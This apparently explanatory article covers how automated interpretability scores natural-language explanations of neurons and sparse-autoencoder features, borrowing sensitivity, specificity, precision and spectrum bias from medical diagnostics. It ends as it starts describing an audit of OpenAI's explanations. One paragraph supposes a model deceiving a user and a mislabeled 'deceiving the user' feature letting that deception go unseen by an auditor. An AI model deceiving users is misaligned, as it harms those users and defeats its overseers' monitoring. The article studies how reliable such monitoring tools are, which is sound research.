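# Measuring specificity and false positives in natural language explanations of neural features

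## What a feature explanation is and how it is scored

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal units of another model respond to. Each description covers one unit among thousands or millions and is usually a phrase or a sentence, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". A fluent description can be wrong, so researchers score each one by how well it predicts the unit's behaviour on text that wasn't used to write it.

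### Neurons, activations and features

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. Each layer contains a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. A neuron is a single position in the middle step of that network, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation on the token. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive.

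Single neurons are hard to describe because they often fire on several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the hypothetical case of a unit that fires on mentions of Socrates and also on mentions of Los Angeles. Any short phrase that covers both would also cover a great deal else.

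A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second and much smaller network meant to pull these combinations apart. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, write its basic form as

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D .$$

Here $x$ is the model's internal state at one token, $h$ is a longer list of feature values, and $\hat{x}$ is an attempt to rebuild $x$ from $h$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make the following quantity small:

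$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises total activity, weighted by $\lambda$, and pushes most entries of $h$ to zero on any given token. Each entry of $h$ is one feature, and the matching column of $W_D$ is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction when active. In the SAEs used in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), fewer than 60 of as many as 131,000 features were active at once.

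Researchers hope that each feature tracks one concept, but results fall somewhat short of this. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features contributing most to total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. From here on, "feature" means either a neuron or an SAE direction, since the methods for explaining and scoring them are much the same. A feature is active on a passage if its value is above a chosen threshold, often zero, and silent otherwise.

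There are too many features for people to examine them all. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that is small by present standards, has 307,200 neurons. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their explanations, lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions. A person working full time and spending one minute on each would need over 400 years.

### From passages to a score

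In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used the example of a hypothetical feature that is active on the word "stop" when "don't" or "won't" comes just before it.

To explain the feature, a researcher first runs the model and its SAE over a large body of text and stores the activations. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens. Even with that much text, 30% of the features in one set of SAEs with 131,000 features per layer fired at most 200 times. Half of those never fired, so they had no activations to explain.

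The explainer, a language model, then receives passages on which the feature was active, with the active tokens marked, and describes what they have in common. Paulo and colleagues gave it 40 passages of 32 tokens each, at a cost of about $200 per million features. Passages with the highest activations tend to produce concise explanations that fit those passages but miss the feature's weaker activity, while passages drawn evenly from all activation levels can produce explanations too vague to be informative.

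A judge, usually another language model, then receives the explanation and a new set of passages and predicts where the feature is active. Finally, the researcher compares these predictions with the feature's real activations on those passages, which are already recorded.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a recent version of this procedure. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each write one-sentence explanations and judge the other's. The explainer receives up to ten of the passages with the highest activation and five more from each quarter of the activation range. The test passages come from separate articles. For each feature, they include up to 50 passages where it fires, 50 random ones where it doesn't, and up to 50 harder ones where it doesn't fire but a feature with a similar direction does. For every passage, the researchers record how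 strongly the judge favours "yes" over "no", which keeps more information than the answer alone.

### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and generation

Simulation is the oldest of the four main scoring methods. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced it at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to Atkinson and Feucht's seminar notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most. GPT-4 then acted as the simulator, using only the explanation and a passage to guess the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.

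The score is the Pearson correlation between real activations $a$ and guessed activations $\hat{a}$, taken over all tokens $t$ of all test passages together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}} .$$

A bar marks an average. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a perfect prediction gets 1. Multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number does not change the score, because it depends only on their pattern.

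Suppose the explanation of the "stop" feature is "the word stop", and the test consists of two passages, "They don't stop here" and "The bus stop closed". Counting each word as one token, the feature has an activation of 8 on the first "stop" and 0 on the other seven words. The simulator guesses 8 on both occurrences of "stop" and 0 elsewhere, so the correlation between guessed and actual activations is 0.65. If the second passage is replaced with "She won't stop singing", where the feature also has an activation of 8 on "stop", the same explanation scores a perfect 1, because the test no longer contains a "stop" on which the feature is inactive. EleutherAI criticised simulation in 2024 for favouring explanations that cover all of a feature's activity, even when they also cover much else.

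The 2023 scores were low. OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reported scores of at least 0.8 for over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons and described most of those high-scoring neurons as not very interesting. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an average score of 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations of 400 neurons from the same release. OpenAI's researchers also used a more demanding score, replacing a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measuring how much GPT-2 XL's output changed. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation as a stand-in.

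Simulation is also expensive, because the judge must produce a number for every token. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with the cheap model GPT-4o mini would cost $4,700 by simulation, but $125 by either of two methods that ask the judge only for yes-or-no answers. Paulo and colleagues also preferred those methods because an SAE feature is inactive on more than 99.99% of text, so the main thing to predict is whether it fires at all. They proposed treating an explanation as a binary classifier, a rule that sorts passages into active and inactive.

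In detection, the judge reads a whole passage and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in it. Suppose the explanation is "the word stop", and the feature is active in "They don't stop here" but not in "The bus stop closed". A judge following the explanation should say yes to both, and the second yes is a false positive. EleutherAI's original version drew five passages from each tenth of the activation range, 50 in all, added 20 random passages where the feature was inactive, and showed the judge five at a time. Random inactive passages rarely contain the word "stop", so this kind of test would seldom catch the error.

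Fuzzing tests an explanation at the level of individual tokens. The judge sees a passage with some words marked and decides whether the marks are in the right place. If capitals represent the marks, "They don't STOP here" is marked correctly and "THEY don't stop here" is marked incorrectly. An explanation that names the right words but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, which is why Paulo and colleagues recommend running both.

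There are two versions of fuzzing, which differ in their incorrect items. In EleutherAI's 2024 version, these were passages where the feature fires, with the wrong words marked. In the version described on Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, they are passages where the feature does not fire, with random words marked, so only this version tests the explanation on such passages.

Generation reverses the procedure. A language model reads the explanation and writes new passages that should activate the feature, and the researcher runs them through the original model to count how many do. From "the word stop" it might write "The bus stop was empty", "Stop the car" and "Please don't stop", of which only the last activates the feature, for a score of one in three. From "the word stop after don't" every passage would activate the feature, although the explanation leaves out "won't". Generation is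 good at catching explanations that are too broad but almost never catches ones that are too narrow. When EleutherAI had a model write ten passages for each of 300 explanations, a significant fraction of the explanations yielded no passage that activated the feature. The group could not tell how much of this was due to the explanations and how much to the model writing the passages.

Atkinson and Feucht describe a variant called SASC (Summarize and Score) that measures how strongly the feature activates, whereas EleutherAI counted successes. The score is the feature's average activation on passages written from the explanation minus its average on unrelated text, measured in standard deviations.

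### What the current tools compute

Research papers have continued to use simulation, although the shared tools have mostly switched to yes-or-no questions. Feldhus and Kopf list eleven studies that used simulation and only one under detection and fuzzing, the paper that introduced those two methods.

SAEBench uses detection, with GPT-4o mini as judge. Each feature gets 14 test passages: two with the highest activation, two more drawn with a preference for high activation, and ten chosen at random. The score is accuracy, the share of the 14 passages the judge labels correctly. If the feature is inactive on all ten random passages, a judge that answers "inactive" every time gets ten of 14 right, or 71%, without using the explanation.

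Neuronpedia publishes fuzzing scores, calculated as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active passages that the judge accepts and the share of silent passages that it rejects. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. The site's description specifies 100 active and 100 silent passages per feature, but the stored runs that Chen examined for GPT-2 small features have 20 active and five silent passages. One wrong answer on a silent passage therefore lowers the score by 0.1. The judges averaged 0.838 over 1,001 such runs, though the way the software builds the items can also reveal the correct answers.

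The third tool is delphi, EleutherAI's open-source library and the successor to the code that Neuronpedia's server runs. The standard example in the library's documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, scores with detection. It reports the counts of each kind of right and wrong answer, along with F1, which combines recall and precision, both defined below. The library also supports fuzzing and simulation, and users can ask for silent passages that resemble the active ones in meaning.

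A score of 0.8 therefore means little without the name of the method, because it could be a correlation over tokens, a share of 14 answers or an average of two rates. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) instead scores detection and fuzzing by how well the judge ranks active items above inactive ones, where 0.5 is chance.

### The explanation as a diagnostic test

Medicine has standard terms for checking one yes-or-no procedure against another. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter by Thomas Newman and Michael Kohn, discusses a study of jaundice in newborn babies. Jaundice comes from a yellow substance called bilirubin, which in rare cases rises high enough to damage the brain. Doctors and nurses looked at each baby and judged how far down the body the yellow colour reached. Their judgment was the index test, the procedure whose accuracy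 is in question. A blood measurement of bilirubin was the reference standard, the procedure whose result is treated as the truth.

Sensitivity is the share of babies with high bilirubin whom the index test flags. It was 97% when yellow skin below the nipple line counted as a positive result. Specificity is the share of babies without high bilirubin whom the test clears, and it was only 19%. Both figures are distorted because the study included only babies already due for a blood test, but they are good enough for the arithmetic here. Either number is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A test that flags every baby has 100% sensitivity and zero specificity.

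Parents of a flagged baby want to know how likely it is that the baby really has high bilirubin. This probability is called precision, or positive predictive value in medicine, and it depends on prevalence, the share of tested babies who have the condition. If 100 of 1,000 babies have high bilirubin, the visual check flags 97 of them and 729 of the other 900, so precision is 97 out of 826, or 12%. If 500 of the 1,000 had high bilirubin, the same examiners using the same rule would achieve a precision of 54%.

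An explanation can be scored much like a diagnostic test. The index test is whether a passage fits the explanation, and the reference standard is the feature's measured activity. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of passages activating the feature that fit the explanation. Specificity is the share of passages not activating the feature that do not fit, although interpretability papers sometimes use the word for something else. A false positive is a passage that fits the explanation but does not activate the feature. For a feature that responds to "stop" after words such as "don't" and "won't", the explanation "the word stop" has perfect sensitivity, but its specificity is imperfect because it also fits a passage about a bus stop. The explanation "stop after don't" has perfect specificity but misses every passage with "won't stop".

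The reference standard is easier to obtain for an interpretability researcher than for a doctor, because anyone with access to the model can run it on another passage and read off the activation. The index test depends on someone deciding whether a passage fits the explanation, and readers differ in care, so a poor judge can make a good explanation look bad. The UCSF chapter describes a similar problem in a contest where pathologists looked for cancer in 129 lymph-node slides. One who spent 30 hours on them was far more accurate than the average of 11 others who took about two hours.

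When a feature is rarely active, an explanation can have high balanced accuracy but low precision. For example, if a feature is active on 100 passages in a million, an explanation with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% has a balanced accuracy of 0.945, which would look excellent on Neuronpedia. But it fits 90 passages where the feature is active and 9,999 where it is not, so its precision is below 1%.

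These errors matter to anyone who uses a label as evidence about a model. Suppose an auditor relies on a feature labeled "deceiving the user" that actually fires only on stories about liars. If the model deceives someone, the feature doesn't fire, and the auditor wrongly concludes that no deception occurred. If the label is instead narrower than the feature, the auditor gets false alarms, because the feature also fires on harmless text that the label doesn't mention. OpenAI already had such uses in mind in 2023, when it wrote that it eventually wanted to interpret its largest models to detect alignment and safety problems, but that its techniques had a long way to go before they could reveal dishonesty. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's explanations and found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

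## Setting up the table of right and wrong predictions

To measure how often an explanation is wrong, a researcher takes a set of passages and records whether each one fits the explanation and whether the feature is active on it. Suppose a feature has the label "someone in the passage is lying", and a researcher has done this for 1,000,000 passages of ordinary text.

| | Feature active | Feature silent | Total |
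|---|---|---|---|
| Passage fits the label | 800 | 500 | 1,300 |
| Passage does not fit the label | 200 | 998,500 | 998,700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The label correctly predicts that the feature is active in 800 passages and inactive in 998,500. The other two cells of the table count its errors. There are 500 false positives, where someone is lying but the feature is inactive, and 200 false negatives, or misses, where the feature is active but nobody is lying.

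Medical papers such as *From blue November to broader diagnosis* letter the four cells *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, reading along the top row and then the bottom one. In those letters, the rates for the lying label are:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{a}{a+c} = \frac{800}{1{,}000} = 80\%$$

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{d}{b+d} = \frac{998{,}500}{999{,}000} = 99.95\%$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{800}{1{,}300} = 61.5\%$$

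Balanced accuracy is 0.90, even though the feature does not activate on nearly 40% of the passages that fit its label. Plain accuracy is 99.93%, barely above the 99.9% that a label fitting no passages would get.

### Choices that come before the counting

The counts depend on what the researcher treats as one case. Suppose the lying feature fires on the word "money" in "Anna lied about the money", but a judge asked which token fits the label picks "lied". Counting by token gives one false positive and one miss, but counting by passage gives a true positive, because the sentence fits the label and the feature is active somewhere in it.

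Some studies use units in between. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests a word or phrase inside a sentence and takes the highest activation among its tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses one target token and up to 32 tokens before it. Text after the target doesn't affect its activation, since these models process text from left to right.

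Longer passages make a feature look more common. If a feature fired at random on one token in 10,000, it would fire at least once in about 0.3% of 32-token passages and 2.5% of 256-token passages. Real activations tend to cluster, so the difference is usually smaller.

Shortening a passage can also change a feature's activation. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, recorded activations in 128-token sequences and then kept only the ten tokens on either side of the active one. Many features no longer fired on the shortened text. The researchers kept a feature only if they could find 15 activating examples and it still fired on at least 90% of the shortened versions. In an SAE with a million features, these two rules removed 79% of the features they had sampled. If the judge sees only a short passage, the researcher should measure the activation on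 that passage, because the activation in the longer text may depend on words the judge never saw.

The table also needs a threshold for counting a feature as active. Zero is a natural choice for an SAE feature, because training pushes most of its values to exactly zero. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) instead count a top share of each neuron's activations as active, such as the top 5%, which sets the prevalence at 5% for every neuron. They also found it hard to choose one cutoff that works well for all neurons.

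Suppose a higher threshold leaves the lying feature active on 500 of the 800 fitting passages and on 50 of the 200 others. With the same label and model, the label's sensitivity rises from 80% to 91%, and its precision falls from 61.5% to 38%.

Deciding whether a passage fits the label needs a rule too. Even "years between 2000 and 2003" leaves open whether 2000 and 2003 count, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* includes both. The lying label raises harder cases, such as a character who says something false by mistake, or a politician who denies a charge that may be true. These cases are best settled before anyone looks at the activations, because a judge who has seen them can decide every doubtful case in the label's favour.

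Finally, the researcher has to choose a body of text. If a feature never fires on that text, the "active" column is empty and sensitivity can't be calculated. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features never fired when the model read the text in pieces of 256 tokens, but 5% never fired with pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE. With text closer to the SAE's training data, 1% never fired, even in the shorter pieces.

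A poor choice of test text can also hide an error in an explanation. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset happens to follow "Hello", the explanation "the word Tom" has no false positives and gets a perfect score. It would score much worse on text where "Tom" often follows other words.

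### Explanation as test, feature as detector

So far the feature's activity has been the truth and the label has been the prediction. Someone who uses the feature to monitor a model reverses these roles. They see the feature fire and want to know whether anyone is lying, so the feature's activity is the prediction and lying is the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues call the first arrangement simulation and the second classification, and regard the choice between them as arbitrary.

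The counts are the same under both readings, but the two kinds of error trade names. The 500 passages with a liar and a silent feature are false positives of the explanation. For the feature as detector they are misses, because someone was lying and the feature did not fire. The 200 passages where the feature fires without a liar become the detector's false positives. The rates trade names as well:

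| Share in the lying example | Value | Explanation as test | Feature as detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active passages that fit | 80% | Sensitivity | Precision |
| Fitting passages that are active | 61.5% | Precision | Sensitivity |
| Silent passages that do not fit | 99.95% | Specificity | Negative predictive value |
| Non-fitting passages that are silent | 99.98% | Negative predictive value | Specificity |

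Negative predictive value is the share of a test's negative results that are right.

Balanced accuracy changes with the reading, from 0.90 for the explanation to 0.81 for the detector. F1 does not:

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c} = \frac{1{,}600}{2{,}300} = 0.70$$

Swapping *b* and *c* doesn't change F1. Reporting F1 therefore avoids the confusion over names, but readers can't tell from it which kind of error is more common. From here on, sensitivity, specificity and precision are defined with the explanation as the test unless otherwise noted.

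### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of bad label with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron fires only on the three pets, so the label "pet" correctly predicts its response to all six. The label "animal" fits every picture, so its sensitivity is 100%, but its precision is 50% and its specificity is zero. The label "dog" has 100% precision but misses the cat, so its sensitivity is 67%.

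A label that is too broad adds cases to the false positive cell, where the input fits the label but the feature is inactive. This often happens when a feature depends on context that the label omits, as when a neuron that responds only to flying birds is labeled "birds". A label that is too narrow adds cases to the false negative cell, where the feature is active but the input doesn't fit the label. Polysemantic neurons tend to cause this because the label describes only one of the things they respond to.

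One label can have both faults. For example, the lying feature might not fire on written lies, which would explain many of the 500 false positives, and might fire on descriptions of card tricks, which would explain many of the 200 misses. Changing the label to "someone is lying aloud, or performing a card trick" would then correct both faults, but a single score such as 0.90 would not show what to change.

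Studies disagree about which fault is more common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* says that automated methods systematically produce labels that are too broad, with high recall and low precision. In an informal check, its researchers had language models turn some of their labels into search patterns and compared these with the features' activity. About half of the labels had an F1 of at least 99.5%, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

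Tian and colleagues saw signs of the same problem when they asked a language model to write text similar to a feature's activating examples. In early trials, the text was less likely to activate the feature when the prompt also included an automated description. After looking at samples, they attributed this to descriptions that were sometimes too general.

The explanations in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) had an average precision of 0.85 and an average recall of only 0.64, so misses were more common than false positives. The paper attributes this to the explanations describing the strongest activations, while the test also included weaker ones. But precision depends heavily on how many passages in the test don't activate the feature, and adjusting for that changes the comparison considerably.

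### What papers mean by "specificity" and "sensitivity"

Published papers use both readings, often without stating which. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of SAEs trained on a one-layer language model, calls a feature highly specific if the concept is usually present when the feature is on. In the lying example, the concept is present in 800 of the 1,000 passages where the feature is on. A doctor would call this the feature's precision as a detector. Clinical specificity covers cases where the condition is absent, which here are mostly passages where the feature is off. Anthropic's measure excludes those passages.

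The Anthropic researchers cared about this number because they wanted to show that their features weren't polysemantic, and a feature that fired on several unrelated things would score badly. They use "sensitivity" in the clinical sense, treating the feature as a detector, so a sensitive feature is one that is usually on when the concept is present.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treats the explanation as the test. Write $q$ for a piece of text, $E$ for the set of texts that fit the explanation, and $a(q)$ for the neuron's activation. Then

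$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{q : q \in E,\ a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q : q \in E\}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\{q : q \in E,\ a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q : a(q) > 0\}|}.$$

Precision here is the share of texts fitting the explanation on which the neuron fires, which Anthropic calls sensitivity. The paper also calls a false positive a Type I error and a miss a Type II error.

Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the chance that it fires on new text resembling its activating examples. They show a language model 15 examples, have it write ten new texts, and count how many activate the feature. They leave out the written explanation because relying on one would make it hard to tell a bad explanation from a feature that fails to fire when it should.

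| Published term | Share in the lying example | Name under explanation as test |
|---|---|---|
| "Specificity" in Bricken and colleagues | 800 of 1,000 | Sensitivity |
| "Sensitivity" in Bricken and colleagues | 800 of 1,300 | Precision |
| "Precision" in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* | 800 of 1,300 | Precision |
| "Recall" in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* | 800 of 1,000 | Sensitivity |
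| "Sensitivity" in Tian and colleagues | Nearest match: 800 of 1,300 | Nearest match: precision |

Some usage is harder to classify. The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes a hand check of 50 explanations, 38% of which failed in some way, and uses the heading "sensitivity" for both labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* says it treats the search pattern written from the label as the ground truth. Taken literally, this makes the feature the test, so a label that is too broad would lower recall. The paper says such labels have low precision, which is right only if the explanation is the test, though its F1 scores are the same either way.

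### The Arabic script feature

*Towards Monosemanticity* includes a worked case with real counts. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which writers of Arabic, Farsi and Urdu use. Instead of asking a judge whether each token was Arabic, Bricken and colleagues calculated a score for the string of text $s$ ending at that token:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}.$$

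The two sides are equal by Bayes' theorem, and the right side is easy to estimate because Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of text characters. The researchers set $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character in the string falls in those ranges and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. With $P(\text{Arabic})$ at 0.13%, an all-Arabic string scores about 6.6 in natural logarithms, and adding an English letter lowers this to about −16.4. The researchers tried strings of different lengths ending at the token and kept the highest score.

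Only 0.13% of the training tokens were Arabic, but Arabic made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activity and the Arabic score, cut off at zero, was 0.74.

The 81% is "specificity" in Anthropic's sense. To calculate the feature's clinical specificity as a detector, we also need its sensitivity, the share of Arabic tokens on which it fires. Suppose this is 70%. The correlation gives some support for that figure. If both measurements were yes or no, the correlation for something this rare would be close to the square root of precision times sensitivity, which would put sensitivity at about 68%. This is only a rough guide, because the real calculation used the strength of the activation.

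A million tokens would include 1,300 Arabic ones, and the feature would fire on 910 of them. If those are 81% of all its active tokens, it also fires on about 213 of the 998,700 tokens that aren't Arabic. Its clinical specificity is then

$$1 - \frac{213}{998{,}700} = 99.98\%.$$

The assumption hardly matters. If the feature fired on every Arabic token, the answer would be 99.97%.

So the same feature is 81% specific in Anthropic's sense and 99.98% specific in the clinical sense. The clinical figure is so high mainly because almost all text is not Arabic. If it were only slightly lower, at 99.9%, and sensitivity stayed the same, the feature would fire on 999 non-Arabic tokens and 910 Arabic ones, so fewer than half of its activations would be on Arabic.

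Many of the misses follow a pattern. In the random examples that the researchers show, the feature does not fire on five cases of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different feature fires in exactly those places. The model also often splits one Arabic character into two tokens, and the feature typically fires only on the second. Counting by token makes the first a miss, but counting by passage would remove most of these misses.

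Some apparent errors come from the score, which treats punctuation as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. In the same study, a DNA feature disagreed with its score on a number of examples. In all but two of them the text was DNA, which the score had missed for reasons such as a space between the letters. So a reference standard can be wrong even when it is a formula. Bricken and colleagues also say they picked these features because they were easy to analyse, so 81% is not a guide to the typical feature.

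### How precision depends on prevalence

Take any number of passages, and let $p$ be the share on which the feature is active. True positives are then a share $\text{sensitivity} \times p$ of all passages, and false positives a share $(1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)$. Precision is the first of these divided by their sum:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)}.$$

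For the lying label, $p$ is 0.001. The top of the fraction is 0.0008 and the bottom is 0.0013, which gives 61.5% again.

Medicine needs this calculation because the proportion of sick people in a typical accuracy study is very different from that in the general population. *The Sky Has Its Limits in COVID-19 Testing* explains that the researcher decides how many sick and how many healthy people to include.

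Tests of explanations work the same way. With 50 active and 50 random silent passages, the lying label would average 40 true positives and 0.025 false positives. Its precision would be 99.9%, compared with 61.5% on the full million passages.

The formula also helps with the disagreement over broad and narrow labels, because labels that looked too narrow on a test could be far too broad for ordinary text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.64. If half of its test items were active, which roughly agrees with its reported accuracy of 0.74, about 11% of the silent items would have been false positives. With the same error rates, the label of a feature active on one passage in 1,000 would have a precision of about 0.6%. This figure is very rough, since the error rates are averages over many features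 and some of the errors may be the judge's.

A label for a rare feature needs extremely high specificity to be precise. To reach 90% precision at its present sensitivity, the lying label could have at most 88 false positives in the million passages, a specificity of 99.99%. A paper that rounds specificity to the nearest percent would report 100% whether the label had 88 false positives or its present 500.

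This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating them as stable for practical purposes, but adds that features of the study or the population can shift them. For explanations, the shift could be large. Recipes and weather reports seldom mention a liar, so the lying label rarely gives a false positive on them. Court transcripts often mention liars, and if one silent transcript in ten mentioned one, the label's specificity on court transcripts would be 90%. The formula can correct for the number of silent passages in a test, but not for the researcher's choice of passages.

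## Choosing the passages to test on

The measured accuracy of a medical test depends on which patients it is tried on. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why so many tests had proved worthless after promising early results. They found two main causes, one of which was that studies had included too narrow a range of patients, both sick and well, making the tests look more accurate than they were. Epidemiologists now call this spectrum bias.

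### Severe cases and healthy controls

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the example of trying out a pregnancy test at an antenatal clinic. Nearly every woman there is either clearly pregnant or a friend or relative who almost certainly isn't. The wider community also includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy, whom the test is more likely to miss.

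Many early studies of diagnostic tests have the same weakness because they compare people who have an obvious form of the disease with healthy volunteers. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call these groups "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". This comparison inflates sensitivity, because severe disease is easier to detect, and specificity, because healthy volunteers rarely have the other illnesses that can set off the test. For example, doctors use the hormone B-type natriuretic peptide to help diagnose heart failure, but Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that kidney failure can raise it too. A study that compares heart failure patients with healthy people will miss those false positives.

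Medical researchers often measure the size of this problem with the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines both kinds of error. The ratio is $ad/bc$ in the letters of the error table, and it is higher for more accurate tests. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a ratio of 16. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of 184 studies in which recruiting patients and controls separately inflated this ratio about threefold. Tripling 16 gives 48, the ratio of a test with about 87% sensitivity and 87% specificity.

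Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) compared 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. Studies with severe cases and healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies of ordinary groups of patients. That estimate comes from only five studies of two tests, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3. The inflation was large for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. Other studies that recruited patients and controls separately had odds ratios only 1.1 times as high. This suggests that most of the inflation comes from leaving out the difficult cases, although the interval for that figure is also wide. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent evidence that both disease severity and separate recruitment affect measured accuracy. The effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than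 for specificity.

Correcting for prevalence doesn't solve this. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a doctor choosing a test for bacterial infections in a practice where 10% of patients with coughs and colds have one. In a study of hospital patients with clear infections and controls from an orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. With those figures and the correct prevalence, the doctor calculates a precision of 78%. In a study of the general population, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%, which gives a precision of only 50%.

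A test's accuracy can also differ between groups without anyone having made a mistake. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed cervical smear tests from 1,781 women. The test had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94% among women attending routine screening, compared with 93% and 60% among women referred after an abnormal smear. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term "spectrum effect" because each pair of figures is correct for its own group.

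Elie and Coste keep the word "bias" for differences that also change the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by this ratio. It was 12.3 in screening and 2.3 in the referral clinic, so a doctor who used the wrong one would badly misjudge a patient's risk. By contrast, in their full model of routine readings, a woman's age affected sensitivity and specificity but not the likelihood ratios. For explanations, a simpler distinction is enough. Variation in a label's accuracy across kinds of passage is a spectrum effect, and bias arises when someone measures accuracy on one mix of passages and quotes the result for another.

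### Strong activations and random text

Tests of explanations often resemble medical studies that compare severe cases with healthy volunteers. They compare the passages with the highest activation to random silent passages, most of which have nothing to do with the label. SAEBench, for example, mixes high-activation and random passages. Pavlou and colleagues describe a similar worry about AI systems that read medical scans. Researchers often validate these systems first on clear examples with and without the disease, leaving out patients whose other conditions resemble it.

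Raising the threshold in the earlier example increased the lying label's sensitivity from 80% to 91%, because the label fits only 67% of the weaker active passages (300 of 450). A researcher who tested only on the stronger passages would overestimate sensitivity by 11 percentage points. Real features show the same pattern. EleutherAI found that explanations predicted weak activity less well than strong activity, and the Arabic feature was much less selective for Arabic when it was barely active.

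Random silent passages distort the result even more. The label wrongly fits about one silent passage in 2,000, so a random sample of 50 has a 2.5% chance of containing a false positive, and a sample of ten has a 0.5% chance. The researcher will almost always measure a specificity of 100%, as they would for a label with no false positives.

The false positives are unlikely to be spread evenly over all text. Suppose all 500 are among 2,000 silent passages about dishonesty. Nobody is lying in the other 1,500, which might be about the history of the lie detector or how to spot a scam. Specificity on these 2,000 passages is only 75%. If the researcher draws the silent test passages from this group, balanced accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.775. A random sample of just ten passages from the group has a 94% chance of including at least one false positive.

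### An audit of 300 high-scoring explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* was the first large demonstration of this problem in a language model. It examined the explanations OpenAI had published a few months earlier. OpenAI had scored each neuron's explanation on ten passages, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random.

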